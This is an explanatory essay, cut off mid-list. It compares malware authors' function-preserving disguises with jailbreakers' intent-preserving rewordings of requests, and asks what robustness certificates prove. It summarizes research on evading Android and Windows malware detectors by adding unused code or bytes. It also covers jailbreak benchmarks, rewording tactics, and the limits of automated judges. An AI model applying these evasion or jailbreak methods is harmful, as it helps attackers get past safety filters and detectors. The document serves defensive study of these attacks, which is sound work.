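# Intent-preserving jailbreaks and function-preserving malware: what robustness certificates can and cannot cover

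## What are evasion attacks, jailbreaks and robustness certificates?

An evasion attack is a change to an input, made when a trained classifier is in use, that causes the classifier to mislabel it. The classifier might be an antivirus product, a spam filter or an image recogniser. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. A jailbreak is the nearest equivalent for language models. It is an input that gets a model to give harmful help that its developers tried to prevent, either by training the model to refuse or by adding filters around it. A robustness certificate, one kind of defence against such attacks, is a proof that no change of a specified kind will alter a classifier's output on a given input.

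Someone disguising malware can change almost anything in the file as long as the program still does what its author wants. This is called a function-preserving transformation. Similarly, a jailbreaker can make an intent-preserving transformation, changing almost anything in the request as long as the answer would still serve the original purpose. Robustness certificates come from research on images, which usually assumed that attackers could make a much narrower range of changes.

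### How detectors judge a program

Malware is software written to do harm, such as ransomware, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment. Static detection classifies a file before the program runs, using the raw bytes or information extracted from them, such as text strings or the system functions the program can call. Dynamic detection runs the program, usually on an isolated machine, and records which files it opens, which settings it changes, and in what order. This gives direct evidence of the program's behaviour, but only for that run, and the program may behave differently on a different input.

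Most of the research concerns two kinds of program, Windows PE files and Android apps. PE ("portable executable") is the standard format for Windows programs. A PE file starts with headers that specify how the operating system should load it, followed by sections of machine code, data and resources such as icons. An Android app is distributed as a package, in effect a compressed archive, that contains compiled code, images and a manifest. The manifest is a file that lists the app's parts and the permissions it requests, such as access to the user's contacts.

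The classifier works on a numerical description of the program, and the set of possible descriptions is called the feature space. The attacker has to produce a real file that runs, and such files make up the problem space. The two spaces can be close. For example, *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) treats a program as a sequence of bytes, which the classifier labels benign or malicious. Even then, a numerically small change may break the program. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) points out that changing one byte in an instruction can make the program crash, whereas an image with a changed pixel is still an image.

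### How a language model comes to refuse

Training a language model to continue text does not specifically teach it to refuse harmful requests, so developers train it further to favour declining certain requests. Many also add safety filters, which are separate classifiers that check the prompt, the answer or both, and stop the exchange if they find harmful content. Vassilev and colleagues consider these filters a useful extra layer of protection but warn that attackers can fool them too, and that the filters may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

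Filters and models differ for the purposes of proof. A filter is a classifier with a short list of possible labels. A model produces free text, so a person or program, usually called the judge, must decide whether that text gives the harmful help the attacker wanted. With a judge, the model can be treated as a classifier with two outcomes, help or no help, but the result is only as good as the judge.

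Models sometimes give harmful answers to plain requests, without any jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) separate these cases from jailbreaks by pairing prompts. A seed prompt asks directly for something harmful, and an attack prompt is a seed prompt transformed by a known jailbreak technique, with the same harmful objective. They began with 264 seed prompts and tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the seed prompts to 18.65% on the attack prompts.

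The mean rise was about 21 percentage points for the smaller models, but three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues do not establish why. Those three models may be robust, they may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak regardless of what it asks for, or they may have failed to interpret the transformed prompt. In the last case, the transformation removed the request's meaning as well as its recognisable form. Judging errors are also possible, and the automated judges did tend to mark safe responses as unsafe.

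### Threat models, perturbation sets and certificates

A claim that a system is "robust" means little without a threat model, which states what the system is robust against. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one, a claim of security is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

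Attackers often want only one kind of error. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious file to pass as benign and has little use for the reverse. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Maple and colleagues assume a weak black-box attacker, who sends one prompt, gets one response and cannot use that response to try again. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker knows everything about the defence except small secrets that are easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers.

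Capabilities are where certificates come in. Write *x* for the original input and *S(x)* for the perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of *x* that the defence is supposed to withstand. If *f* is the classifier, a certificate at *x* is a proof that

*f(x′) = f(x)* for every *x′* in *S(x)*.

A robustness certificate guarantees that the output stays the same, but not that it is correct. If a detector labels a piece of malware benign, that mistake may have a valid certificate. Even a useless detector that labels every file benign could be certified at every input, for any choice of *S(x)*.

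In most work, *S(x)* is a ball containing everything within some distance *r* of *x*. The certified radius at *x* is the largest *r* for which the proof holds. Certified accuracy at *r* is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least *r*. Because it counts only correct labels, it also addresses the problem of the useless detector. Suppose a detector labels eight of ten test files correctly, and five of those eight have a certified radius of 3 or more. Its ordinary accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy at radius 3 is 50%.

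It may seem odd that anyone could prove something about every point in a ball without checking them all. One widely used method is randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the exact guarantee for pictures with Gaussian noise, the bell-curve kind. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the winning label takes at least a share *p* of the vote (more than half), then the vote cannot change within a radius of

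*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the picture can move only so much of the noise cloud across a decision boundary. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9 the radius is about 0.64, and with *p* = 0.99 it is about 1.16. In practice one must estimate *p* from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated probability. Cohen and colleagues set the chance of a wrong certificate at no more than 0.1%.

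Distance here is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of the full 255 brightness steps to one pixel, 25 steps to each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 but only 12% at radius 3.0. Later work improved on this, and Huang and colleagues cite 71% at radius 0.5. Even so, certified accuracy generally falls as the radius grows, because a guarantee over a larger radius is stronger and holds for fewer inputs.

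### Proof against testing

The alternative to a certificate is to attack the system and see what happens. Researchers call the result empirical robustness, and most published figures for malware detectors and language models are of this kind. But a claim that a system is secure also covers attacks nobody has tried yet. Random testing can miss failures that an attacker, who doesn't search at random, could find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

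Testing a defence against known attacks does not show that it is robust, because their inventors tuned them against earlier defences. A fair test uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Defences have a poor record against such attacks. Huang and colleagues report that, months before a leading machine learning conference in 2018, researchers had broken six of nine defences accepted there, and that they broke another thirteen defences not long after.

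If a certificate's proof is sound, no attack inside its perturbation set *S(x)* can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of. *MACER* (2020), a paper on training classifiers for larger certified radii, states that the certified radius is never larger than the robust radius, which is the true distance within which the output stays constant. Most practical methods can therefore fail to certify an input that is in fact safe. So for a fixed threat model, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under the best known attack is an upper bound. The upper bound falls whenever someone finds a better attack. Neither bound applies to inputs outside *S(x)*.

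### Why the sets were small

The habit of defining *S(x)* by size comes from image recognition, where it made sense because people can't see a small enough change to an image. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that a neural network classified correctly and added a faint pattern. The pattern changed each pixel value by no more than 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The network then labelled the picture a gibbon, though it looked the same to a person.

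Their explanation is that tiny changes add up. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average size *m*. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε*mn*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and *m* = 0.01 the sum rises by more than 10, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

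Changing one pixel's brightness from 120 to 121 does not change what a picture shows, and neither does changing every pixel by at most one step. This justified the size limit. Within a small enough ball around the original picture, the *true* label stays the same, so any change in the classifier's label must be an error, and no person has to look at the altered pictures to confirm it. A computer can also check whether a picture is in the ball by subtracting the original from it.

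But this argument establishes only that small changes preserve the true label. Changes that preserve the label can also be large, and an attacker with something to gain has no reason to keep them small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright detector. Real pirates crop the picture or re-film a television screen. Viewers can see that the image has changed but do not mind, because they can still watch the fight. The paper puts malware in a further category, in which the attacker may produce any input that carries a working payload, and human perception may not matter.

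Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on the size of a change match real threats badly, and say that in malware detection the attacker must preserve the malicious behaviour, not keep the change small. They defend the limits because they make the problem precise enough to make progress on, and because a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. That seems right, but it makes robustness to small changes a minimum requirement, and meeting it is weak evidence of robustness to larger ones.

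### One edit to a five-word sentence

Text and programs have no pixel values to nudge, so the usual measure of size is edit distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Take the sentence "Please close the kitchen window", count in whole words, and let *S(x)* be everything within edit distance 1. Among its members are

- "Please close the kitchen window" (no edit)
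- "Please close the window" (one deletion)
- "Please close the small kitchen window" (one insertion)
- "Please shut the kitchen window" (one substitution)
- "Please open the kitchen window" (one substitution)

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the set has 109,996 members, most of them gibberish. A defender could run a classifier on every one, and if the label never changed, that would be a certificate. At edit distance 2, the set has several billion members. For a program and a radius of 128 bytes, Huang and colleagues estimate that this brute-force method would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries, so defenders need a proof that avoids enumeration.

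The fifth sentence on the list asks for the opposite of the original. Every image in the panda's set kept its true label, but here one edit reverses the meaning, so a classifier that ought to tell "open" from "close" *should* change its output within the set. "Could you shut the kitchen window?" makes the same request as the original but is three edits away, outside the set. "It's freezing in here, and the draught is coming from beside the stove" might well get the same window closed, though it shares almost no words with the original.

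A certificate at radius 1 would be true but would not cover either of those two sentences. Malware authors and jailbreakers can choose inputs like these, which are many edits away from the original but serve the same purpose. So even when a certificate's proof is sound, we still have to check whether *S(x)* contains the inputs that real attackers send.

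## What must malware authors preserve when they disguise a program?

*MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020), a study of evasion attacks on detectors for Windows programs, defines function preservation as zero difference in function between the original program and the altered one. If a change fools the detector but stops the malware from working, the attack counts as a failure, even if the change is tiny.

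The condition is easy to state but hard to check, because you can't tell everything a program will do from its file. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) broke the attacker's task into four constraints, worked out when an attack must exist, and attacked two Android malware detectors.

### From programs to numbers

Let *z* be a program and φ the feature mapping, which turns the program into the numerical description *x* = φ(*z*) that a detector works on. DREBIN, a much-studied Android detector, describes each app as a long list of ones and zeros. For example, one entry records whether the app requests a certain permission, and another whether its code contains a certain web address. Let *s*(*x*) be the detector's score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign", so a program passes as benign when *s*(*x*) is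 below zero.

An attacker who knows the detector can calculate which entries of *x* to change. Turning the new list back into a program is much harder, and Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Many programs share the same list, and some lists match no working program, so φ has no inverse.

The attacker also cannot change a program gradually until it is classified as "benign", as one can with a photograph, because an app, for example, either requests a permission or does not. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a program that writes to a file. It is not obvious whether the smallest change would be to read from the file instead or to write to the Windows registry, where the system keeps its settings, and either change might break the program.

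The attacker therefore has to modify the program itself. A transformation turns one working program into another, and an attack usually applies several in a row. *T*(*z*) denotes the program that results from applying the whole sequence to a program *z*.

### The four constraints

*Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make automatically. For instance, an attacker may be able to add code but not remove any.

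*Preserved semantics* means that the altered program still behaves like the original. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike on every input, so Pierazzi and colleagues count them as equivalent if they match on every test in a chosen suite.

*Plausibility* means that the altered program looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Plausibility is more subjective, and checking it often requires human judges.

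*Robustness to preprocessing* means that the disguise survives any cleaning the defender does before classifying the file. If the disguise consists of code that can never run, a defender who deletes such code first will see the original malware. In an extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) call this constraint "absent artifacts".

Pierazzi and colleagues describe a range of earlier attacks in these terms. Here are two of them beside their own attack on Android apps:

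| Constraint | Photograph with altered pixels | Windows program with bytes added at the end | Android app with harmless code added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Any valid pixel value | Adding bytes at the end | Adding code from other apps |
| Preserved semantics | A cap on the size of the change | The original code stays as it was | The added code never runs |
| Plausibility | The same cap | Not considered | The code comes from real apps |
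| Robustness to preprocessing | Not considered | Fails if the defender strips redundant bytes | Survives removal of redundant code |

A single limit on how much the photograph can change preserves both its semantics and its plausibility. The attacks on programs have no such limit because they preserve function in other ways.

Preserved semantics is the only one of the four constraints that a malware author cannot avoid, because malware that no longer works is useless to its author. Plausibility matters only if somebody will look at the file, and robustness to preprocessing matters only if the defender cleans files first. The available transformations depend on the attacker's tools, which can improve.

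This constraint is looser than full equivalence, because ransomware hidden inside a game has to work but the game may not need to. It is also stricter than passing a few tests, since, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, the altered version has to handle whatever inputs it receives on the victim's machine.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Pierazzi and colleagues then write the attack as a search for the best sequence *T*. With two labels, malicious and benign, it comes to this:

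- **Minimise *s*(φ(*T*(*z*))) over the available sequences *T*.** Using only changes within its means, the attacker makes the program look as benign as possible to the detector.
- **Subject to τ(*z*) = τ(*T*(*z*)) for every test τ in the suite.** The original and the altered program give the same result on each test of function.
- **π(*T*(*z*)) = 1 for every plausibility check π.** The altered program passes each check of whether it looks genuine.
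- ***A*(*T*(*z*)) = *T*(*z*) for every preprocessing step *A*.** Each cleaning step that the attacker expects leaves the altered program as it is.

The attack succeeds if the score drops below zero, so the attacker does not need to find the true minimum.

These lines also describe a perturbation set, which contains all the programs *T*(*z*) that meet the constraints. The definition doesn't use a distance or radius. A certificate for a detected piece of malware would prove that the score stays above zero for every program in the set.

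### Side-effect features

An attacker can seldom change one feature of a program and leave the rest alone. Code that calls a certain system function also has to supply the values that the function expects, and it may rely on further code elsewhere. All of this can show up in the detector's description of the program. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features and write them as η. If the attacker was aiming for *x* + δ, the altered program will actually have the features

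φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η.

Suppose a detector adds up a fixed weight for each feature it finds, and a piece of malware scores +1.0. Adding a feature with weight −1.5 by itself would lower the score to −0.5, and the program would pass as benign. But if the code that carries this feature also brings in another with weight +0.8, the score is +0.3 and the detector still catches the program. If the extra feature had a weight of −0.2 instead, the side effect would help the attacker. In general, the attacker cannot calculate the side effects, η, in advance, and the same added code may have different side effects in different programs.

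Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about when attacks exist. One shows that a successful attack in the feature space is necessary for an attack with a real program. This is because any altered program that fools the detector has a feature vector, and the difference between that vector and *x* is a successful change of features. That change also satisfies the limits on features that follow from the four constraints, because a real program produced it.

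This is useful to defenders. A proof that no permitted change of features alters the label also rules out evasion by any real program, whatever its side effects, but only if the permitted changes include every change that a real, working program could produce. A ball around *x* may leave out many of those changes.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) used similar reasoning in *PAD* to train Android malware detectors. During training, they let the simulated attacker ignore side effects and change any number of modifiable features. A detector that resists this larger set of changes also resists the smaller set available to a real attacker. This may reduce accuracy, because the detector also has to resist changes that no real program could show.

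In practice, training gives only partial protection. On one of their two datasets, Li and colleagues' detector caught at least 83% of the altered malware under 27 attacks, but only 54% when the attacker tried to imitate each of 30 harmless apps in turn and used whichever attempt worked.

The other result gives a sufficient condition. If a feature-space attack exists and the attacker can make every permitted feature change exactly, with no side effects, then an attack on the real program must also exist. Someone editing a photograph can nearly do this, because each pixel can change independently, but someone editing a program usually cannot. Attackers can still succeed without meeting the condition, as the experiment on Android apps shows.

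### The attack on Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues collected apps from 2017 and 2018 and labeled them with VirusTotal, a service that runs many commercial scanners on a file. They counted an app as harmless if no scanner flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and discarded the rest. This left 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps. They used about two thirds of these for training and the others for testing.

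Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of it. DREBIN adds up the weights of the features it finds, so a handful of heavily weighted features can decide the result. Sec-SVM limits how large any one weight can be, which forces an attacker to change more features. Even without an attack, Sec-SVM caught only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330 for DREBIN, although Pierazzi and colleagues attribute part of the loss to their own implementation.

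Pierazzi and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew everything about the detector. The attacker took malware that the detector had caught and added code from harmless apps, placed so that it would never run. The researchers tested two versions of this attack against each detector. The weaker version only had to get the malware's score below zero, while the stronger one had to get it well inside the usual range for harmless apps.

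In all four settings, every app that the attack software produced evaded the detector. This 100% success rate excludes the apps on which the software failed. When the aim was only to push the detector's score below zero, the software completed 89.5% of the apps for DREBIN and 80.4% for Sec-SVM. For the stronger attack, it completed 85% and 73.3%. These are the success rates if we count software failures as failed attacks.

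Pierazzi and colleagues blame the failures on bugs in a research tool they used and see no theoretical obstacle. They may well be right, and an attacker could fix bugs. But failures were more common in settings that required more added code, which suggests that large additions are harder to make cleanly. Adding the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps, so speed was not much of an obstacle.

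### Why a cap on feature changes means little here

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, as its designers intended, but this did not make the altered apps much more unusual. Pierazzi and colleagues compared general statistics of the altered apps with those of harmless ones. Most fell within the normal range, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM looked much like those that evaded DREBIN.

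Pierazzi and colleagues give little weight to a cap on feature changes because a single piece of added code can switch on many features at once, so the number of changed features poorly measures the attacker's effort. An earlier attack on Android detectors changed at most 20 features, and the original evaluation of Sec-SVM measured robustness by how many features an attacker needed to change. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that this kind of measurement makes the defence look stronger than it is.

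Small changes have some advantages for an attacker. Song and colleagues remove unnecessary changes from their altered programs because fewer changes are less likely to break the program. This also shows which changes fooled the detector, and they found that one or two were often enough. But a defender who assumes small changes is relying on a preference that attackers may abandon once small changes stop working.

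### Does the altered program still work?

All these evasion rates measure how the detector labeled the altered programs. They matter only if those programs still do their harm. Researchers support that claim either by arguing that their method of changing the programs preserves the harm or by running the altered programs.

Pierazzi and colleagues rely mainly on the argument that the original behaviour should be intact because they only added code, and the added code never runs. This approach, called preservation by construction, is still common. *RAMP* (2026), for example, describes an attack on the training data of Windows malware detectors. It sampled 1,000 altered files for each type of change and confirmed that all of them still had the structure of a valid PE file, but it did not run any, on the grounds that the changes preserved function by design.

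But a change designed to be harmless may still break a particular program. *PhantomCall* (2026), another study of attacks on Windows detectors, compared the behaviour of 1,706 programs before and after alteration, and 147 (8.6%) failed the comparison. In the attacks on two of the detectors, the main cause of failure was malware that stores extra data at the end of its own file. The added content left this data unchanged but pushed it further along the file. These programs seem to look for the data at a fixed position and no longer find it there.

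The software that makes the change can also go wrong. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, reviewed attacks on Android detectors and concluded that many of them often produce broken apps, even if they are designed to keep the apps working. They count the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues among these, because moving whole pieces of code between apps brings in a lot of other material. Scano and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, so they had a reason to find fault, but the failure rates that Pierazzi and colleagues report also support this criticism.

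Running the program gives more direct evidence, though how much depends on the test. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started each altered app on an emulator, a simulated phone. They call this a smoke test, a check that nothing is badly broken, and acknowledge that it could not explore every path through the app. Scano and colleagues object that such tests can miss whether the malicious code still works. That code often runs in the background, so an app may open normally after its harmful part has stopped working.

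In their own test, they simulate the same user actions on the original and the altered app, look for crashes, and check that the altered app's record includes the sensitive system functions the original called. They use a physical phone, partly because much modern malware can recognise an emulator and behave differently on one. This is better evidence than a successful launch, but it covers only the functions they monitor and the parts of the app that the simulated user reaches.

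Li and colleagues ran a simpler comparison for PAD. They drew 100 apps at random from each of two datasets and altered them with three attacks. A program then sent random taps and other inputs to the apps that could be installed. They treated an app and its altered version as having the same function if both ran the same activities (roughly, screens). They checked the apparent failures by hand, since random inputs can produce different results by chance.

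By this test, at least 65 of 89 altered apps from one dataset (73%) and 58 of 84 from the other (69%) kept their function. The attacks did not cause all the failures, since only 80 of 89 and 76 of 86 unmodified apps passed. Out of 100 apps sampled from each dataset, 15 fewer passed after the most damaging attack in the first and 18 fewer in the second. Li and colleagues found that the reasons for this drop included Android rejecting some of the added code and some apps stopping when they detected that a function's name had changed.

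These figures could still be too high. The test covered activities, so it could miss damage to code that runs in the background. Also, Li and colleagues describe a manual review only of the apps that seemed to have failed.

Tests can also wrongly count a working program as broken. *Tarallo* (2025) presents an attack on detectors that watch how a program behaves. The researchers ran each original and altered program five times and found that the altered program kept its function in 89% of cases. They think some of the remaining differences may be due to chance, because a program does not always do exactly the same thing twice.

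No finite number of test runs can prove that the altered program always behaves like the original, since the next input may expose a difference. Malware that stays inactive during testing is a particular problem, because the two versions match even though the harmful part was never tested. Li and colleagues list formal verification, a mathematical proof that the function is preserved, among the open problems.

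Published evasion rates are therefore probably too high in many cases. But an attacker can test the altered versions, discard those that fail and try again, so the broken programs don't amount to protection. Song and colleagues' software already does this by returning the original program to the queue for another attempt if the altered version behaves differently.

### Why the PE format leaves so much room

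Changing a single byte can break a Windows program, but malware authors can often add a great deal of content without affecting how it runs. Windows loads the parts of a PE file that the headers refer to, and the processor then follows the instructions from the starting point the headers give. Content that the headers don't refer to, or that no instruction ever uses, normally makes no difference to what the program does.

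The format has to be this flexible because programs vary so much. One may carry hundreds of images and another none. Some include debugging information, which helps programmers find faults but is not needed to run the program. The headers can therefore list as many sections as the program requires, of whatever size. Rosenberg and colleagues note that executables range from several kilobytes to several gigabytes, so a file does not look suspicious just because it has grown. An image classifier, by contrast, usually receives a fixed number of pixels, all of which belong to the picture.

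If a static detector learned from all the bytes in its training files, any byte in a new file can affect its score, including bytes that have no effect on the program's behaviour. Attackers exploit this by changing the file without changing what the program does. Song and colleagues tested such changes on 5,000 pieces of Windows malware, with an attacker who could see the detector's verdicts but not how it worked. These changes evaded two machine-learning detectors in 74% to 97% of cases and commercial antivirus products in 32% to 48%.

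A defender can remove unused content before classifying a file. This works against some attacks, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that it may remove bytes added at the end of a file. But the programs that broke in *PhantomCall* were apparently using data stored at the end of their files, so a defender cannot safely assume that everything there is unused.

Added content also shows that the usual measures of the size of a change fit programs poorly. Inserting 4,096 bytes near the start of a file may leave the program working exactly as before. Yet the edit distance between the two files is 4,096, and in a position-by-position comparison, nearly every byte after the insertion may differ because the original content has shifted.

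## What must a jailbreaker preserve when rewording a request?

A malware author has to keep the program working. Researchers usually say that a jailbreaker has to preserve the "intent" of a request, but they use this word for at least three things: the person's goal, the meaning of the words, and the usefulness of the answer for that goal. The three often go together, so they are easy to confuse.

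### A forged sick note

Suppose a pupil's goal is to miss a test on Friday. She asks a chatbot to forge a note from her mother saying that she has flu, and the chatbot refuses. An answer is useful to her if it helps her miss the test, even if it doesn't include a forged note.

The same words can serve different goals. If the pupil asks for a note to the school "saying that my daughter has flu", she has typed exactly what an honest parent might type, so the chatbot cannot tell from the text which of them is writing.

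A request with a different meaning can also serve the same goal. The pupil might ask for a sample absence letter to put in a handbook for new parents. Plenty of people could make that request honestly, but the pupil would only have to fill in the names to use the letter.

The chatbot may also do what the words ask without helping the pupil. It might write the forged note in the style of a fourteen-year-old, so the school rings her mother and she has to sit the test. The attack has then failed, even though her goal and words have stayed the same and the chatbot has not refused.

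The pupil can change the meaning of her request, as she does with the handbook, without changing what she wants. She may also change her mind and settle for help with cheating in the test. In either case, an answer is useless to her if it does not help her get what she wants. The usefulness of the answer therefore corresponds to malware's ability to function.

We can write this as a condition. Let *g* be the goal and *u(a, g)* the usefulness of an answer *a* for that goal. A reworded request *x′* preserves the intent if

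*u(a(x′), g) ≥ t*,

where *t* is the lowest usefulness the attacker would accept, and *a(x′)* is the answer the model would give to *x′* if it did not refuse. Without that last clause, a rewording that the model refused would not count as preserving the intent, and every defence would look perfect. Malware raises no such difficulty, since a program that an antivirus product blocks would still run on a computer without one.

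### Intent as researchers measure it

Published tests of intent preservation often look at the meaning of the words. *DARWIN* (2026), a study of jailbreaks and the filters meant to stop them, uses a language model to judge whether a disguised prompt keeps the intent of the original. The judge compares the action requested, the intended outcome and any essential details, and must answer "not preserved" when unsure. It may not use the original goal to fill gaps in the disguised prompt. This is sensible, because a judge given the goal could read it into almost anything. But the pupil's handbook request would probably fail the test, even though the answer would get her out of school.

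*DARWIN* scores the answers separately and counts a jailbreak as successful only if the answer fulfils the harmful goal without any deviation. The answer score is closer to what the attacker cares about.

A rewording can also preserve only part of a request's meaning. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, rates reworded instructions from 0 to 100. A 100 means the same goal in different words, 75 means a minor detail has changed, and 50 means a significant secondary goal has been added or removed. A yes-or-no definition of preservation needs a cutoff on such a scale.

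Small differences in wording can change the goal a model infers from a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts requesting the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics remotely. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. An answer to either would have been equally useful to someone with bad intentions.

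Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI also classify prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious from the text alone, and acknowledge that this can be subjective. Under their revised policy on illicit behaviour, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, but the person's goal still counts if they state it. For example, the model should refuse someone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information they want is general enough to give to anyone else.

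An attack can also make an application misbehave without giving the attacker what they wanted. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, give the example of an attack meant to reveal an application's hidden instructions that instead makes the application stop producing any output. They count this as a successful jailbreak whose effect does not match the attacker's intent, and a developer might well want to count it as a jailbreak too.

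### The four malware constraints applied to prompts

The four constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues set out for malware carry over only in part:

| Constraint on malware | Where it fits prompts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can send only what the service accepts, up to a maximum length | Almost any text is a valid prompt, so this rules out little |
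| Preserved semantics | The answer must still serve the attacker's goal | The meaning of the words may change, and usefulness is harder to test than function |
| Plausibility | It matters if staff review conversations and suspend accounts | Usually nobody reads a prompt before the model answers it |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The attack must survive any rewriting before the prompt reaches the model | The text itself need not survive unchanged |

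Prompts are much harder to break than programs, because a language model can usually respond correctly despite a spelling mistake. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an essay on the state of research into attacks on machine learning, lists successful jailbreaks ranging from role-play to strings of gibberish. The gibberish also shows that plausibility matters little when only a machine reads the prompt.

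The malware condition on preprocessing, that cleaning leaves the file unchanged, would be far too strict for prompts. If a service paraphrased every prompt before passing it to the model, hardly any would come through unchanged, but some jailbreaks might still work. The attacker needs only for the paraphrased prompt to get a useful answer.

### The model has to understand the request

A jailbreaker must keep a disguised request understandable to the language model. If the disguise is too thorough, the model misinterprets the request and the attacker gets nothing useful. Malware doesn't have this limit, because a computer will run a disguised program whether or not a detector recognizes it.

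This holds even for crude disguises such as unusual spellings or encoded text, which, as Rao and colleagues note, still depend on the meaning of the hidden message. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *LLM Censorship*, where they argue that filters cannot reliably screen disguised answers. Their argument assumes that the model can carry out any transformation the user describes, but they accept that the models of the time often made mistakes. So a rewording that preserves the intent for a capable model may destroy it for a weak one.

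The target model must still be able to understand the reworded request, which gives defenders an opening that a static malware detector does not have. A model that understands a request well enough to answer it may also understand it well enough to refuse. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains models to identify the main intent of an instruction before deciding how to respond.

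But this opening has limits. A separate safety filter may be a smaller model than the one it protects, so an attacker can look for a disguise that only the larger model can decipher. Neither model can infer a goal from text that contains no evidence of it. A chatbot may interpret the request for a handbook letter correctly and still be unable to detect that a pupil wants to miss a test.

### Working programs and useful answers

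Confirming that altered malware still works can be hard, but one can at least run it and see whether, for example, it encrypts files. The usefulness of a model's answer to a reworded request is a matter of degree, and somebody has to judge it.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, describe a range of standards for a successful jailbreak. The loosest requires only that the model comply, even if its answer is wrong. The strictest requires the answer to be relevant to the harmful goal, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. Order matters because about 40% of the 807 responses they sampled from existing datasets set out a sequence of steps, and one misplaced step can spoil a procedure.

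They then applied their strict standard to a sample of answers that earlier benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks. On three of the four benchmarks, between 22.1% and 51.0% of these answers failed to meet it. Many recorded successes may therefore have been of little use to an attacker. The looser standard can still suit a developer who wants to know about every failure to refuse.

The strict standard also needs a judge, and judges make many mistakes. Wu and colleagues collected 154 answers that models had written to look harmful but contain deliberate errors. Five existing judging methods accepted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks, and the team's own method accepted 42%. They did not check every answer for errors, so some of these verdicts may have been right.

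In another test, the researchers reordered steps in 137 ordinary how-to guides so that the instructions no longer worked. One widely used judging method changed its verdict in only 1.5% of the cases it had first accepted, compared with 61% for the researchers' own method. The widely used method therefore mostly missed a change that would matter to an attacker following the instructions.

People are not necessarily better judges. Rando and colleagues point out that someone without expertise can hardly tell whether instructions for a bomb would work, and researchers can't reasonably build one to find out.

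The comparison with malware is closer when the harmful help is a program. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents 91 tasks that language models refuse and whose answers a computer can check, so a fluent but wrong answer does not count as a success.

Usefulness also depends on what the attacker already knows. Rando and colleagues mention the trivial case of someone who asks a model to repeat a harmful text they supplied themselves. The output's content is harmful, but the person has learned nothing from it. A definition based on usefulness excludes this case, which seems right.

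### What kind of attacker is a jailbreaker?

Malware authors usually start with an existing payload, such as code that encrypts a victim's files, and want to get it past a detector. A jailbreaker may have nothing to start from, and may accept any request that gets a useful answer. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by how free they are to choose the input:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that no person can detect. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real case that required this and found no compelling one.
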